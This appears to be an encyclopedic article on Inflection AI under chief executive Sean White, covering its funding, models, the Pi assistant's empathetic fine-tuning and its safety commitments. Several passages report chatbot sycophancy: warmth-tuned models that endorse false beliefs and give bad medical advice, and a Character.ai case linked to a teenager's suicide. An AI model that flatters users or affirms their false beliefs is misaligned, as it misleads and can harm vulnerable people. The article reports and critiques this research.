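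The third, Boundaryless, was a European specialist in robotic process automation, software that carries out routine office tasks by following fixed steps. It complemented a partnership with UiPath, which makes such software. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user, can also work by reading a screen and choosing where to click, but White estimated in March 2025 that this succeeded 40% of the time. With UiPath, the language model handled the parts of a task that required interpretation, and UiPath's software then did the parts that had to come out the same way every time. White called this arrangement a "stepping stone" and expected the screen-reading method to improve as speech recognition had.

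The company had about 70 employees by December 2024, and White thought it had become slightly larger than the original Inflection. In August he had said it was still smaller than in January, when it employed 50 to 70 people, so it grew quickly in the autumn, probably in part because of the acquisitions.

### Money and models

White said in December 2024 that he was not raising money. When Hays asked whether any remained from before he started, he replied that he was not ruling out raising more, "but we have plenty of runway". White did not say where that runway came from, but Hays reported that it was left from the $1.3 billion round of 2023. That seems to conflict with the reports that investors had been repaid.

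The two accounts can both be true. Even if the licence fee went to investors, Inflection could still have had money left from its 2023 round, and it also had Microsoft's enlarged line of credit. It would have needed much less money than before once it stopped paying for ever larger training runs. But Inflection has not published its financial accounts, and if the credit line was an important part of its funding, the company depended on Microsoft more than White's description of it as independent suggests.

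In November 2024 White said that Inflection was no longer competing to build next-generation models. When Tech Brew asked him about this four months later, he replied that Mittal had just announced a new family of them. He explained that he had given up the race to build systems with 500,000 or a million GPUs. Inflection was still making models with more parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) than its earlier ones. They used a "mixture of experts", a design that activates only part of the model for each piece of text and so needs less computing power to run.

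Inflection had stopped competing to build the largest models but still made models, so the November statement was broader than the company's policy. In the same interview, White still called the new models "state-of-the-art" and Inflection one of seven leaders in building frontier models, the most capable kind. He based this claim partly on unwritten knowledge of how to train very large models successfully, which he compared to the knowledge in "alchemical texts". The comparison weakens his claim, because unwritten knowledge leaves with the people who have it, and most of them had gone to Microsoft a year earlier.

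## White's case for emotionally intelligent and trustworthy AI, 2024 to 2026

White had another reason for staying out of the contest to build the largest models. Many of the companies in it were pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. In March 2025 he told Tech Brew that this race was "a distraction for us". He preferred to "augment people and augment organizations", and called the choice between the two aims "a design criterion". He did not argue that AGI was impossible or that other companies should stop pursuing it.

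His preference for augmentation predates Inflection and fits his experience with the Smithsonian botanists, who warmed to his software once they saw it as an assistant. The events company HumanX, summarizing an interview with White before its March 2025 conference, gives the example of software that completes a doctor's paperwork, leaving the doctor more time with patients. White said in the interview that machines were "coming to us, learning our language" for the first time in history.

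In December 2024 he described a more ambitious version of this idea to Hays, in which people could converse with data from a car, a company or the planet as though it were an entity. He thought AI developers had probably used up the free material on the internet but were nowhere near exhausting the data that companies and individuals keep private. Augmentation was a commercial strategy as well as a principle, because Inflection was selling systems that worked on a customer's own data.

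Whether a system augments people or replaces them depends partly on the customer. Inflection's plans in May 2024 included customer support agents, according to VentureBeat, and Shelton, the chief operating officer, mentioned a financial company that needed weeks to train each new contact-centre employee. A chatbot that answers those calls may help callers but put employees out of work, and White's criterion does not determine whose interests the design should serve.

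### What emotional intelligence adds

White told VentureBeat that the leading language models had plenty of knowledge but were "not necessarily actively listening". Hoffman gave the example of asking several models how to console a friend whose cat had died. Most gave him a list, such as sending flowers or offering help with daily tasks. Pi responded with a question about what kind of support the friend would want. This was more useful than another list because the best advice depended on something only Hoffman knew.

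White gave his own example from a family visit, when he asked Pi where to find a good muffuletta sandwich. When he next opened the app, back in San Francisco, Pi asked whether he had managed to try one. He found this "crazy and magic". The exchange is better evidence of memory than of emotional intelligence, because Pi could ask the question without reading his feelings. White also uses "EQ" to cover context and intent, which makes the term broad enough to include nearly anything a considerate assistant does.

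Inflection trained its models on conversations in which real people discussed emotional matters. It then applied what it called "empathetic fine-tuning". Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on selected examples, changing its weights, the numbers that determine its replies. According to White, this keeps a personality stable, while a model that gets its personality only from written instructions "will frequently get confused about which personality it is". Mittal, the chief technology officer, said the fine-tuning was almost as large as the original training and that the company had hundreds of thousands of examples to draw on.

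In his May 2024 post introducing the new management, White claimed that Inflection had "hands down, the world's top empathetic" language model. The claim was hard to check because, as Shelton acknowledged to VentureBeat, the field had no widely accepted benchmark for emotional intelligence. Shelton said Inflection planned an initiative to establish one. A professor at the University of California, Berkeley, had found in 2023 that Pi did better at empathetic conversation than ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard. This offered the claim some outside support, but the test compared the previous management's product with models that have since been replaced. Mittal thought competitors would need at least a year to catch up. OpenAI released GPT-4o, which expressed more emotion, the same month.

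### Eighty-eight emotional states

White wrote in *HumanX*, an undated post about his appearance at the conference, that Pi "maps out 88+ emotional states over time" to improve its understanding of people and the quality of the conversation.

White did not list the states, explain how Pi estimates them, or say how often the estimates match what people feel. One common approach uses a classifier, a program that scores each message against a set of labels. A message might score high for disappointment and low for anger, and the system would keep a running record of the scores to guide later replies. A language model could also estimate the states without a separate classifier.

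Accuracy matters more than the number of labels. Disappointment and discouragement are hard to tell apart in a line of text, even for someone who knows the writer. In 2024 Mittal said that no labelled collection of emotional conversations existed, so it would help to know who supplied the labels for 88 states and how closely they agreed.

White also addressed sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the cost of accuracy. He wrote that Pi's purpose was to know a user "well enough to be genuinely useful", not to mirror the user's personality, but he gave no test results to show that Pi achieves this. A model can also be sycophantic without mirroring anyone's personality. If a grieving man writes that his doctors hid a cure from him, a comforting reply may be inaccurate.

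Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) studied that conflict in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*. They fine-tuned five language models of different sizes and designs to give warmer replies, then compared each with its original version on tasks where mistakes can do harm. The warm models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher. They gave wrong facts and bad medical advice, endorsed conspiracy theories, and were more likely to affirm a user's false belief, especially when the user expressed sadness. They scored about as well as the originals on standard benchmarks, so a developer relying on those benchmarks could miss the problem.

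This is a serious challenge to White's claim, because Inflection also builds warmth into its models through fine-tuning. But Pi was not among the five models. Inflection used far more training material than the experiment did, and some of it may have taught Pi to disagree kindly. The same method would suit Pi well, comparing its errors on factual questions asked with and without a sad message and a false belief attached. Inflection could also run the test on its models before and after empathetic fine-tuning.

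### Trust and people in distress

White told Tech Brew that trust "takes so long to earn, and you can lose it in seconds". He gave the example of Character.ai, whose chatbots play fictional characters and companions. He said the company had had "some really bad incidents" that were bad for people and for the AI industry. He did not name the incidents, but by then several parents had sued the company, including the mother of a 14-year-old Florida boy who had killed himself after long conversations with one of its chatbots.

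White cited Inflection's status as a public benefit corporation as part of the case for trusting the company. He said it let Inflection make choices that were better for society, with the board's support, and gave people "a way to at least ask us" why they should trust it. He liked the structure because "we get to have a discussion".

That claim is modest, and the law supports little more. In Delaware, where most venture-backed American companies incorporate, directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh its stated benefit against shareholders' financial interests. Only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, and the company must regularly report its progress to them. If Inflection is a Delaware company, Pi's users can ask it for reasons but cannot force it to give them.

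White imagined users asking how they could know that Inflection would not "just make some decision and abandon us". Axios had reported plans to phase out Pi, so they had grounds to ask, though the export tool gave users some protection.

Some of those users bring Pi serious problems. White told Hays about a message he had received over Thanksgiving in 2024 from an IT worker in India. The man had had suicidal thoughts, and people on a Reddit forum suggested he talk to Pi. He did, and wrote that he was feeling much better. White thought people tended to "discount the feel good parts of this".

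The message is a good reason to take Pi's benefits seriously, but weak evidence that Pi is safe for suicidal people, because those it helps are more likely to write to the chief executive than those it fails. White did not say whether Pi had directed the man to professional help. Fortune (2023) reported at Pi's launch that Inflection had designed it to do so when a conversation suggested that someone might be in danger. In October 2023 the company said it had also worked with mental health professionals to test how its models handled sensitive conversations. White inherited this work, but an account of how Pi now performs in such conversations would be more informative than the original design or a grateful message.

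He also mentioned a video message from the same holiday in which someone's mother said she used Pi all the time. "I'm not sure what that means for humanity, but it's great," he said. Any chatbot company would welcome heavy use, but it is less clear whether it is good for the user.

### The return to consumers

On July 21, 2026, with White still chief executive, Inflection AI (2026) launched Inflection AI Labs, an initiative for public experiments and research. Its first experiment was Pi Journeys, which adapts to events in a person's life, such as becoming a parent, caring for a relative or changing careers. The main Pi assistant also got better memory and voice, and tools for reminders, to-do lists and shopping.

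Pi Journeys takes account of a user's contacts and relationships. Inflection calls this relational intelligence, a term that also covers retaining knowledge of the user over time. White places it last in a progression, after IQ, emotional intelligence and "agentic" intelligence, the ability to act for someone. Inflection planned to bring relational intelligence to business customers within six months, according to a summary of VentureBeat's *Inflection AI returns to consumer market with Pi Journeys after Microsoft upheaval*. Pi also now ran on several fine-tuned models working together instead of a single model of Inflection's own.

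White argues that current assistants are too transactional, answering a request but leaving out the people it concerns. VentureBeat describes Pi Journeys as a "memory prosthetic", an aid to remembering that is supposed to make human contact easier without replacing it. For example, if the software reminds a caregiver about her brother's job interview, she can call him. White said in July that Inflection wanted AI that "brings you closer to the people in your life".

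This is a plausible way for software to help. But the memory that lets Pi suggest calling a brother also makes Pi better company, and the caregiver might tell Pi about her day instead of telling her brother. Pi's memory also stores information about people who may never have agreed to it, whereas the donors to Mozilla's Common Voice volunteered.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested some of the effects of regular chatbot use in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks under one of nine conditions, which combined three types of chatbot (text, neutral voice or more engaging voice) with three types of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). Participants sent more than 300,000 messages in total.

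The voice chatbots at first seemed better than the text ones at reducing loneliness and emotional dependence, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness than open-ended ones, but less dependence. In every group, people who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, depend on it more and socialise less with other people.

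The researchers randomised the type of chatbot and conversation, but participants decided how much time to spend beyond a small daily minimum. Heavy use may therefore have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have used the chatbot more. The study also had no comparison group of people who did not use a chatbot. ChatGPT lacked Pi Journeys' information about a user's contacts and its stated aim of encouraging people to see them. The study's findings are a reason for Inflection to measure how much time its users spend with friends and family, but they cannot be used to predict the result.

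Inflection published its *State of Consumer AI Research Report 2026* (2026) with the launch, based on a survey of more than 1,000 Americans who had used an AI assistant in the previous week. When asked which future abilities they would value, 80% of respondents chose at least one emotionally supportive role for AI and 55% chose more than one. Inflection took this as a sign that AI was becoming more relational.

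The survey measured interest in a list of possible roles among people who already used AI, but not whether they would use such a product or benefit from it. Inflection also sorted respondents into five groups, and the one that prioritized emotional understanding was the smallest, which fits poorly with the company's strategy.

White and Inflection have also described the product's role in different ways. In *Sean White on Inflection and AI frontiers* (2024), an episode of the podcast Possible, White and Hoffman discussed why AI "isn't a human; it is a tool". By July 2026 Inflection was calling Pi Journeys "a genuine partner that grows with" its users. People may demand less proof from a partner than from a tool, and may find a partner harder to give up.

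How the company makes money will affect which of these Pi becomes. In 2023 Suleyman told Fortune that users should eventually pay for Pi, so that Inflection would not need to sell their data or attention. The July 2026 announcement does not give a price or explain how the new shopping tools will earn money. A subscription would weaken the incentive to maximise time spent with Pi, while advertising or sales commissions could strengthen it.

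### Safety commitments before and under White

White supports openness about safety, with one exception. In late November 2024 he attended a dinner for companies that had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. He told Hays afterwards that he wanted "as much sharing as possible around AI safety", but that companies could not share evaluations of whether a model can help someone build a virus, because the tests contain dangerous information. The exception is reasonable and narrow, since a company can withhold the test questions and still publish what risks it tested for and what it would do if a model failed.

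Inflection made its White House commitments in July 2023, eight months before White arrived. The company's *Our Policy on Frontier Safety* (2023), published that October, gave an independent in-house safety team the power to delay a launch. It also promised a technical safety paper and, by the end of the year, a public programme to reward people who reported flaws.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for public evidence that 16 companies had kept their commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and counted documents available by the end of 2024. Inflection met 11 of the 30 indicators, scoring 36.7% against an average of 53.3%. At least 14 of the 16 companies met seven of the indicators that Inflection met. Inflection and ten other companies scored zero on protecting model weights.

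Inflection did stand out on one indicator, as only it and Google had shown that they empowered their trust and safety teams, partly by authorising them to use a full range of tools against malicious users. That wording closely matches Inflection's October 2023 policy, so it probably earned the point for a team that existed before most of its staff left for Microsoft.

The score covers both managements and draws only on public documents, so it is a poor measure of White's own record. A smaller episode is easier to attribute to him. MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories about their progress for an article in July 2024, when White had been in charge for four months. Wang and colleagues note that all but Inflection replied.

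On May 21, 2024, during White's tenure, the UK government named Inflection among 16 companies that had agreed to the AI Seoul Summit's safety commitments. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework was supposed to define how much risk would be intolerable and what the company would do if a model approached that point.

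Inflection had not published a framework by December 2025, ten months after the deadline. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by the independent AI evaluator METR, includes it among six companies that had signed but published no framework. Twelve companies had published policies by then, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Inflection's 2023 policy bars the release of models that fail internal tests, but it does not substitute for a framework because it does not define the level of dangerous capability at which the company would stop.

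In March 2025, a month after the deadline, White called Inflection one of seven leaders in building frontier models. That weakened the defence that the most severe risks now lie elsewhere, which a company that no longer competes to build the largest models might reasonably argue. A smaller developer could also start from METR's sample framework, written for companies whose models are not yet at the frontier.
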